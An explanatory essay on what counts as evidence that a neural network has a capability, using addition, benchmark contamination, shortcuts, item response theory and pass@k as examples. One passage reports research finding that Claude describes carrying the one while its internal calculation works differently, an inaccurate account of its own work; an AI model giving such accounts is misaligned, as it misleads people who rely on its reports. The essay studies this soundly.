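# What counts as evidence that a trained neural network has learned a capability

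## What does it mean to say that a network has a capability?

In machine learning, a capability is something a model can reliably do under suitable conditions, not just something it did once. Developers, regulators and researchers often claim that a model can translate, write working code, pass a bar exam or deceive a person. They cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from the model's answers, from how its behaviour changed during training, or from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Each kind of evidence supports some conclusions and not others. Addition is useful for comparing these kinds of evidence because everyone knows what addition is and researchers have studied how networks add at every level, from the networks' answers down to single units.

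A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns one list of numbers into another. The adjustable numbers in the calculation are called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. The parameters stay the same from one input to the next, but the intermediate numbers the network computes, called activations, change with the input.

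A network's parameters start out random. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not choose the method the network learns for producing good outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the developers of the Claude models do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

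A language model is a network that continues text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numbers. The network takes these tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share a running list of numbers for each position in the text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares this list to the notes on a jury-room table, where a new panel of jurors comes in each day, reads what it can use and leaves notes of its own. Models differ in how they turn numbers into tokens. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) analyzes arithmetic in Llama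 3 8B, an open model from Meta in which every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. Such a model produces "57" in one step instead of writing a 5 and then a 7.

### Four ways to get 57

Suppose that a model receives "23 + 34 =" and returns 57. Several quite different things could have happened.

The model may have memorised the answer. Sums are common in text, and a complete table for two-digit numbers has only 8,100 entries, which is small for a network with billions of parameters. Or it may have followed a heuristic, a rule that works on some inputs and fails on others. One such rule is to add each column of digits but drop any carry from the units. It correctly gives 57 for 23 + 34, where nothing carries, but gives 51 instead of 61 for 27 + 34. Since 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits need no carry, the rule gets 55% of two-digit sums right.

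A third possibility is a general algorithm, a procedure that works for any numbers, at least up to some size. It need not be the one that children learn. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that the related model Llama 3.1 8B encodes a sum as a set of positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 10, the number 57 falls on the same point as 7 and 47, but on the circle of period 100 the three numbers fall on different points. The model uses the same 28 neurons, the small units inside a layer, for this whether the question is about plain numbers, months, weekdays or hours. Finally, the answer may be luck, since a program that picks tokens at random will eventually print 57.

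Real networks do not always fit neatly under one of these descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each contribute a little towards the right answer, rather than with memorised sums or a robust algorithm. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn the calculation itself without such hints. Since the model's explanation doesn't match its calculation, asking it is a poor way to find out which of the four descriptions fits.

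### Competence and performance

Most writers on this question start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts, competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance is how that knowledge shows, under constraints, in actual use. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence, for example, still knows the grammar. Applying the distinction to networks seems to require that they know things, which is disputed. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids this problem by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge.

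Performance and competence can occur without each other. A student can do well in an exam by cheating, or do badly despite knowing the material because they panic. For Millière and Rathkopf, the network equivalent of the cheat is a giant table of memorised sums, which cannot answer a new sum. A network with a general algorithm for addition would be competent even if no human adds that way. They think researchers are much quicker to question whether a good score shows competence than whether a bad score shows a lack of it, and they list three kinds of obstacle that can hide a competence.

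A network may fail to show a capability it has because the task makes an extra demand. Hu and Frank asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, and separately compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Another obstacle is too little computation. A model that has to answer at once may fail a problem that it solves after writing out intermediate steps. The last obstacle is interference. Small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round as hours do on a clock face, can form a general procedure while leftover memorised answers still cause errors on new sums.

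Llama 3.1 8B often adds correctly even when its final answer is wrong. To answer a question such as which month comes twenty months after October, the model adds 20 and 10, then converts 30 back into a month. It often gets the month wrong. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition problems, where the model would print the number it had computed. For month questions the model had answered incorrectly, it printed the correct sum 63 percent of the time. A wrong month is therefore good evidence that the model cannot reliably answer questions about months, but only weak evidence that it cannot add.

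*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that the natural place to locate a model's competence is in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and treats its answers to prompts as performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from psychology, in which a base model (one that has not yet had the additional training under study) may be unable to answer a test about false beliefs in the required format but still assign the right completion a higher probability. The proposal suits grammar better than arithmetic, because a model that had memorised the sum could assign a high probability to 57 after "23 + 34 =", just as it could print 57. Any version of the distinction between competence and performance also requires someone to specify the ideal conditions.

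### The conditional analysis

The most detailed attempt to answer this question comes from two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin by defining the terms of the claim. The evaluator chooses what counts as performing the task. For adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. The evaluator also has to say what the model is. Harding and Sharadin identify it with its parameters and its architecture, the layout of the calculation. They treat everything else as background conditions: how a program splits text into tokens, how it samples the output, and how it words the prompt containing each pair of numbers.

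They think most practitioners work on the assumption that a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. This definition accounts for the panicking student, since a model that fails under one prompt may still succeed under another. It also excludes UNIFORM, their example of a program that picks every token at random, since UNIFORM never does X reliably.

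Researchers disagree widely about how reliably a network must succeed to count as having a capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats a question as within reach if the chance p of a right answer in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the success rate to exceed zero by a definite margin, to exclude lucky guesses. It also shows that a run of failures proves little, since the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent after 128 attempts without success.

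But no degree of reliability is enough, which is Harding and Sharadin's main objection. They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. If he has memorised the labels of these vases, or if he sorts by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones, his record does not show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, if a prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, nobody would take the model's answer of 57 as evidence that it can add. The same trick can work for every sum, because a prompt template can be any rule for turning a query into text, including one that writes the correct sum into every prompt. With that template, a model that merely copies would always be right, and the common view would imply that it can add.

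They fix this by adding a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. As shorthand, they say that the model would succeed if it "tried". Here "tried" means only that a description such as "it is adding" predicts the outputs better than rivals such as "it is repeating the number in the instruction", and it does not imply will or awareness.

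To find out whether a model is trying in this sense, they change the input and watch the output. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. Replacing 23 with 24 should turn 57 into 58, while rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still give 57. The prompt that dictates 57 fails because the answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24. They also consider a prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the sum. The model will be right about one time in eleven, which is above the lenient threshold for capability, and in ten attempts it has a 61 percent chance of being right at least once. It still fails the test, because swapping "+" for "plus" is likely to change the answer. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, published in 2023, had already described competence similarly, as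 performance that depends causally on the properties relevant to a task and is invariant to others.

In a full evaluation, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that do not qualify as attempts, and measures how often the remaining ones are correct. A wrong answer can still be an attempt. For example, a model that adds without carrying answers 51 to 27 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they plausibly qualify as attempts, and its many errors lower its measured success rate. The number of discarded outputs also matters, because success on a handful of remaining attempts supports only a weak conclusion.

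The account also applies to refusals. Developers often train models on human preferences so that they decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly lowers how often a model tries, without changing what would happen if it tried. They concede that if training left no prompt that could make the model try, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They point to a possible fix, which adds the requirement that some action available to the model would lead to X.

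### Who chooses the conditions, and which changes count

The definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, so one properly tested success can establish a capability, but a failed search for such conditions never quite rules one out. The definition also leaves open how much help is fair, such as whether the model may write out its working or use a calculator. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and they acknowledge that this is largely a convention. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators should report, including the model's version, sampling settings, available tools, token limits and, where relevant, hardware. Reporting these details makes evaluations easier to compare, but it does not establish which conditions were the right ones.

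Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, treat a model's score on a question as its underlying ability on that question, plus shifts due to wording, settings and context, plus random error. Tests for people usually treat such shifts as noise that averages to zero, but the shifts are systematic for language models, so the evaluator has to decide which of them belong to the ability and which obscure it. In Jo and Wilson's trial with seven open models, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on one of them once the calculation gave more credit for harder questions. Estimates of social reasoning from the same answers also rose markedly when the calculation allowed for poor knowledge of the world as a separate explanation for mistakes.

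The test by changed inputs has a similar gap, because deciding which changes are relevant already requires knowing how the task works. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes both numbers, but a perfect adder should still return 57. A tester who counted every change to the numbers as relevant would wrongly fail the adder. This is easy to avoid with addition, but in medicine we may not know enough to use the test. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who wonders whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case and looks for the model's record on similar cases. Which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which are what the doctor was asking about.

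Researchers also disagree about whether memorisation counts as a capability, and more testing would not resolve this. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a lookup table is competent at addition. Harding and Sharadin allow that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries, and by the same reasoning a network that stores all 8,100 two-digit sums can add two-digit numbers. Much of the conflict is about scope, since the table fully supports the claim that the network can add two-digit numbers but supports no claim about longer ones. If two methods give the same outputs under all conditions, however, no test of outputs can distinguish them, and Harding and Sharadin accept that an evaluator may then have to look inside the model.

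### A ladder of claims

Looking inside makes it possible to say more than that a model can add, and the additional claims come in order of strength. For 23 + 34 they are these:

1. The outputs are right: the model returns 57, and the correct sums for other pairs of numbers.
2. The information is present: someone who sees only the activations can work out that the sum is 57.
3. The information is used: altering those activations alters the answer accordingly.
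4. The network carries out this algorithm: its parts perform the steps of a particular procedure for getting from 23 and 34 to 57.
5. The algorithm explains the behaviour on new inputs: it predicts which untried sums the model will get right, and which mistakes it will make on the others.

A claim about a network can be true while the next stronger one is false. Llama 3.1 8B encodes the months in a circle, and Feucht and colleagues could recover that circle from the activations at the month's position in every layer they examined. But their experiments indicate that the model does arithmetic with months using its circles for ordinary numbers instead of the month circle.

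The study by Nikankin and colleagues provides evidence on every claim in the list. They began with sums that Llama 3 8B answers correctly. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to pick the answer out of a thousand possibilities. It did so with high accuracy from the sixteenth layer onwards, which establishes presence. To test use, they ablated, or silenced, groups of neurons. Silencing the neurons behind one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems to which it applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. To identify the procedure, they matched neurons to recognisable rules, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range or when the first number is even, and could do this for 91 percent of the most important neurons.

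Their evidence is weakest on the model's mistakes. They expected fewer heuristic neurons to be available for sums the model gets wrong, but found more. Their second guess, that the neurons' combined push towards the correct number would be weaker on wrong answers, fit the data better. The difference was slight, though, in a sample of 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones.

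## What can be inferred from right and wrong answers?

Most claims about what a model can do are based on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Using the score as evidence of an ability requires assumptions about how often a model would answer correctly without the ability and incorrectly with it.

In educational testing, the guess probability is the chance that a test-taker without the skill answers correctly, through luck or a shortcut, and the slip probability is the chance that a test-taker with the skill answers wrongly. Jo and Wilson show how AI evaluators could use both. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can add, and we give it a multiple-choice sum with a guess probability of 25 percent and a slip probability of 10 percent. A right answer raises that chance to 78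 percent, and a wrong answer lowers it to 12 percent.

Now suppose the sum was in the training data, so that even a model that cannot add would be right 90 percent of the time. A right answer then leaves the probability that the model can add at 50 percent, where it started. If instead the answer format is so awkward that a model that can add fails 60 percent of the time, a wrong answer lowers that probability only to 44 percent. Much of the dispute about benchmarks is about how often models without an ability answer correctly and how often models with it fail.

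### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It is common because developers train language models on text from the internet, where researchers publish their benchmarks. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects evidence that contamination inflates scores. On one science benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 65 percent of the public physics questions but only 26 percent of newly generated ones. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since new numbers can make a calculation harder. Fodor also cites an estimate that familiarity with a type of task raised the scores of the older GPT-3 models by about 20 points.

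Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because developers usually keep their training data secret. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is also unclear how different a question has to be to count as new. For a model that has read "23 + 34 = 57", the question "34 + 23" is hardly new, but "2,319 + 3,408" probably is. Most tests fall between these cases, and people also do better on questions that resemble ones they have seen before.

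Contamination is a particular problem when a test is supposed to measure originality. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that models that had never seen the method did poorly, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so we can't tell from their scores whether they are better researchers or remembered the answer. Neither fully solved the task even though it knew of the method, so not knowing the method cannot have been the only obstacle.

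A model can also score well on questions it has never seen without having the ability they are meant to test. A classic example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied BERT, a Google language model that did well on the standard test. They suspected that such models relied on word overlap, answering that the second sentence followed whenever it reused the words of the first. So they wrote pairs for which this rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT got most of these pairs wrong, far more than it would have by guessing at random.

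The standard test did not reveal this because word overlap and inference usually occur together in ordinary examples. Arithmetic tests can have the same flaw. The rule that drops the carry would score 100 percent on a test with only sums that need no carrying.

### Changing the question but not the answer

Rewording a question without changing its right answer can reveal a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin's test by changed inputs does this for individual queries, and Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use it to score models. They start from a rule instead of a list of questions. Their rule concerns order: if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Carl, then Amy is in front of Carl.

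In Jiang and Zhai's test, a program generates a queue of people, describes it in shuffled statements about neighbours, and asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. It then writes a second version of the same problem, reversing the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffling them all again. The queues range from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each length. A model counts as competent only if it gets both versions right at every length.

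When a model is tested on pairs of original and reworded problems, its average accuracy is the share of pairs where it gets both versions right plus half the share where it gets only one right. Different patterns of answers can therefore produce the same average. On queues of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73 percent, but it got both versions right in only 57 percent of pairs and just one right in about a third. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini had similar accuracy on the original problems (70 percent) and the reworded ones (72 percent). But it also got just one version right in a third of pairs, missing the original about as often as the reworded version.

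The choice of words also affected accuracy. When the problems used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93 to 71 percent. It answered "yes" to 78 percent of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better with left and right than with front and behind, so the ranking of the two models depended on which pair of words was used. The researchers also trained a smaller Qwen model on worked examples that used other relations. It reached 100 percent on the relations it had practised but barely improved on front and behind. The gains from a second training method, which rewarded right answers, did carry over to front and behind.

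Success on this test is weaker evidence than it seems, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The question is always about the two ends of the queue, so a model can answer it without following the chain. Amy is at one end, so her name appears in only one statement. If that statement puts her in front of somebody, she must be in front of everybody else.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. The condition for competence allows no mistakes, so by that standard anyone who ever makes an arithmetic mistake cannot add. GPT-5.4 got 77 percent of the original problems right when it had to answer without reasoning first, and 99.9 percent of the same problems right at its highest reasoning setting. It would be odd to say that the model gained the rule about order only when the setting changed. But even at the highest setting, on queues of 2,048 people, it got 94 percent of the original problems right and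 only 65 percent of the reworded ones. These long problems were also presented differently from the shorter ones, so length may not be the only cause of the failures.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Even if a model answers every version of a question correctly, the question may not test the intended ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. FrontierMath's designers wrote that its hard mathematics problems demand deep understanding. Fodor objects that this may be true only of people, since the test checks a numerical answer, which a model might find without that understanding.

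One way to check construct validity is to compare benchmark scores with performance on the work they are supposed to predict. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. They give several reasons why a benchmark score might mislead, including that designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

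In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On the work tasks, which were graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

An overall index can hide differences of this kind because it combines results from different kinds of tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the index for two slightly earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Epoch's work tasks also have limits, since they come from a single organisation whose preferences shape the grades. Still, a gap of 17 points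 is good evidence that the index leaves out something this work requires.

### When a wrong answer hides an ability

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Millière and Rathkopf's first kind of obstacle is the auxiliary task demand, a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. The answer format is a common example. Fodor cites a study in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 points, which he takes as a sign that models lack a robust grasp of the problems. But the order of the options doesn't affect how much a question requires models to know, so the result could equally mean that the format hides some of what they know. Hu and Frank found that auxiliary demands reduce smaller models' performance more than larger models', so part of the gap between a small and a large model may come from how well they cope with those demands.

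Another extra demand is finishing within a token limit. Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5-27B reason about the queues but cut it off after 24,000 tokens. When it finished, it was right almost every time, but when they counted unfinished answers as wrong, its accuracy was 87 percent on the original problems and 79 percent on the reworded ones. Accuracy on finished answers is better evidence about whether the model can work out an order, although it leaves out the problems that took too long. Accuracy on all the problems is more useful to someone who has to pay for the tokens.

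Comparisons between models and people are often unfair because the two take the test under different conditions. Researchers had found that language models did worse than people on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2022 that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When given a short prompt, which contained much less than the human training, large models outperformed the people. Unequal conditions can also favour models. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning assignments with an eight-hour limit, both people and models could submit trial solutions and see their scores. Fodor notes that people had little time to do this, while models could quickly try many slight variations.

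Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who ignore such problems show anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging models by how people would perform. One form of this bias is to assume that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. Another is to see that a model does as well as people but in a different way, and to take the difference as evidence that its method is not general.

The second criticism applies to Fodor's discussion of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models did about as well on its hardest questions as on the easier ones, whereas human experts outperformed non-experts by more on the hard questions. Fodor reasonably infers that models probably answer in a different way from people, then asks whether they rely on superficial heuristics. Answering in a different way is not by itself a reason to think they do. Llama 3.1 8B adds using positions on circles,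 which is not how children add, and whether that method is general depends on which sums it gets right.

The charge of bias gives a reason to look for obstacles and unfamiliar methods, but it is not evidence that a particular model has a hidden ability. Researchers still have to remove the obstacle and see whether the model succeeds.

### Does patchy performance show that there is no real ability?

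Sceptics often argue that a model that really had a capability would not fail at slight variations of the task. Fodor describes tests of whether GPT-4 could keep track of a person's false belief. It scored nearly 100 percent on some versions and zero on two others. In another study, ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic problems fell by 70 percent when the problems included irrelevant information. These models are old, but the argument does not depend on the model.

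Grzankowski and colleagues compare the sceptic to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers. The general argument is that a model with an ability should succeed at every task that requires nothing more. If it fails one of these tasks, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

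Grzankowski and colleagues accept that inferring a missing capability from a failure can be sound, but only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good. For example, some models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, and the miscount shows little about whether the model can count.

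People also fail in patchy ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Nobody concludes that they can't tell Moses from Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died.

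This reply is useful only when the alternative explanation leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong, because otherwise it could excuse any failure. If tokens cause the mistake about "strawberry", then putting spaces between the letters should help. If the riddle's familiar wording causes the mistake about the surgeon, the model should do better when the same facts appear in a story that doesn't resemble the riddle. If the errors remain after the tester removes the supposed obstacle, the sceptic's case is stronger.

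The pattern of errors is often more informative than their number. BERT's errors followed word overlap, as we would expect if it relied on overlap. GPT-5.4's errors about queues of up to 1,024 people almost disappeared when it could reason at length, as we would expect if it had a workable method but too little room to use it. GPT-4's zero scores on false beliefs, taken alone, fit either kind of explanation.

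Whether wrong answers count against an ability also depends on what the ability includes. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem: the more finely we describe an ability, the easier it is to find a case that falls outside it. ChatGPT's trouble with irrelevant information counts against its ability to add if that ability includes picking out the relevant numbers in a story. If that is a separate skill, ChatGPT may add perfectly well. Patchy performance is therefore good evidence against broad claims, such as that a model can handle arithmetic in any setting, but much weaker evidence against narrow ones. To conclude that a model has no real ability, a sceptic also has to explain its successes, as McCoy and colleagues did with word overlap.

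### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson think these disputes persist because evaluators rarely specify what they mean by a capability. They argue that a score is evidence of a capability only when combined with a theory of how the capability produces right and wrong answers. People who report a plain average are already using one such theory, classical test theory, usually without realising it. It treats each score as a true score plus random error and, in its usual form, weights every question equally.

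Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, accounts for how difficult each question is. In a simple version, the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model with ability 2 has a 73 percent chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 3. A fuller version also accounts for differences in how much each question reveals about ability.

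Other theories divide ability into separate skills. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing. To find out, an evaluator has to decide which skills each question needs and whether it needs all of them or just one, then compare the wrong answer with answers to other questions.

Under all these theories, if a benchmark asks each question in only one way, no amount of data can separate the model's ability from the effect of the wording. A success rate of 80 percent on a question could be an underlying rate of 90 percent lowered by the wording, or one of 70 percent raised by it. Asking in several ways helps only if the effects of wording average out to zero across the versions in the test. Nobody can fully check this, because nobody knows all the ways people would naturally ask the question.

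Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card with each result, explaining what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, which conditions the evaluators varied, and whether the conclusions hold under a different theory. They accept that engineers need quick, simple benchmarks to compare versions of a model, but say that people reuse the scores to make claims about progress or safety, for which the assumptions matter. One objection is that a test should predict real-world results, whether or not anyone can interpret its scores. Jo and Wilson agree that a test should ultimately be judged by its predictions, and say that a theory makes it clearer what the scores predict. Their trial supports the claim that the choice of theory changes the estimates, but it was not designed to show which theory predicts best.

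### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to both interpret and predict AI performance. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating a question on one kind of demand, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven of the rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person, both of which make a question harder without requiring more ability. The researchers also record how hard each question is to guess.

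The rubric for length separates a question's length from the mathematical ability it requires, which a plain score mixes together. Suppose a question contains ten easy sums and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 95 percent of the time will pass only about 60 percent of such questions. Because ten easy sums require no more mathematical ability than one, the question gets the same rating for quantitative reasoning as a single sum but a higher rating for length.

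Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings the people agreed on. GPT-4o's ratings revealed problems of construct validity in several benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions that was supposed to test logical reasoning also made heavy demands on many other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. Some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

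To measure an ability, the researchers plot how often a model succeeds at each level of one demand, using only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It got 62 percent of the relevant questions right. If someone filled the test with copies of the hardest questions, that figure would fall below 40 percent, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3. Repeating this measurement for all 18 demands produces an ability profile. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, most likely because the second demand exceeds its ability.

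Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each of 15 models to estimate, from a question's ratings, the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two programs that use the question's text, a fine-tuned language model and a program based on standard numerical codes for words. The figures below are the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. They are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. A coin toss would score 0.5.

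| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From text, fine-tuned language model | From text, word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned language model. They outperformed it on new material, by the widest margin on new benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. Overall accuracy can't be used to predict which questions a model will answer correctly, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

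But the predictions got worse on new benchmarks, and the drop was largest for models that reason before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in their collection, which has few questions hard enough to challenge such models, and expect more varied questions to help. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage of hard questions is now more serious. The collection also contains only text, and only about 300 of its questions involve understanding other minds.

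The results are also more direct evidence for the ratings than for the ability profiles. The prediction program learns any pattern that links ratings to right answers, so it would work just as well if some of the 18 abilities were not distinct properties of the model. Several of the ratings rise and fall together, which makes it harder to tell which demand caused a failure. The rubrics also describe demands in terms drawn largely from human psychology. Another model may be able to answer from memory a question that GPT-4o rates as difficult reasoning. The rubric for unusual questions is meant to catch such cases but relies on GPT-4o's estimate of how likely a question is to have appeared before, not on a search of the other model's training data.

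## Does training teach a capability or bring out one that was already there?

A higher score after further training does not by itself show that a model learned anything new. Suppose that accuracy on 100 addition problems rises from 30 to 60 percent. The model may have solved the same 30 problems on every attempt before training and now solve 30 more. Or it may have solved each problem on 30 percent of its attempts and now solve each on 60 percent. In the second case, the model could already solve every problem some of the time, and training only made it more consistent.

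Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, through training or a better prompt. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for safety. If a dangerous ability is latent in a model, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If the model lacks the ability, they have to supply much more information.

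Most of the dispute is about reinforcement learning. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and can then train it further in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

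### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before training, researchers let it try many times and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 percent chance per attempt will usually look incapable if it tries once, but its pass@128 is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72 percent. Pass@k for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

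Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The evaluator collects n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

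where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose that one of four attempts is correct. Three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 percent. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 25 percent into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this gives 44 percent, and on average the shortcut comes out too low.

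Extra attempts can make a large difference. Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with 100.

Repeated failure proves little about whether a model can solve a problem. The earlier figure of about 2.3 percent after 128 failed attempts at one problem is a 95 percent upper bound on the chance of success per attempt, because a model with that chance would fail 128 times in a row about one time in twenty. A model with a 1 percent chance would do so 28 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 straight failures.

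### Base models catch up

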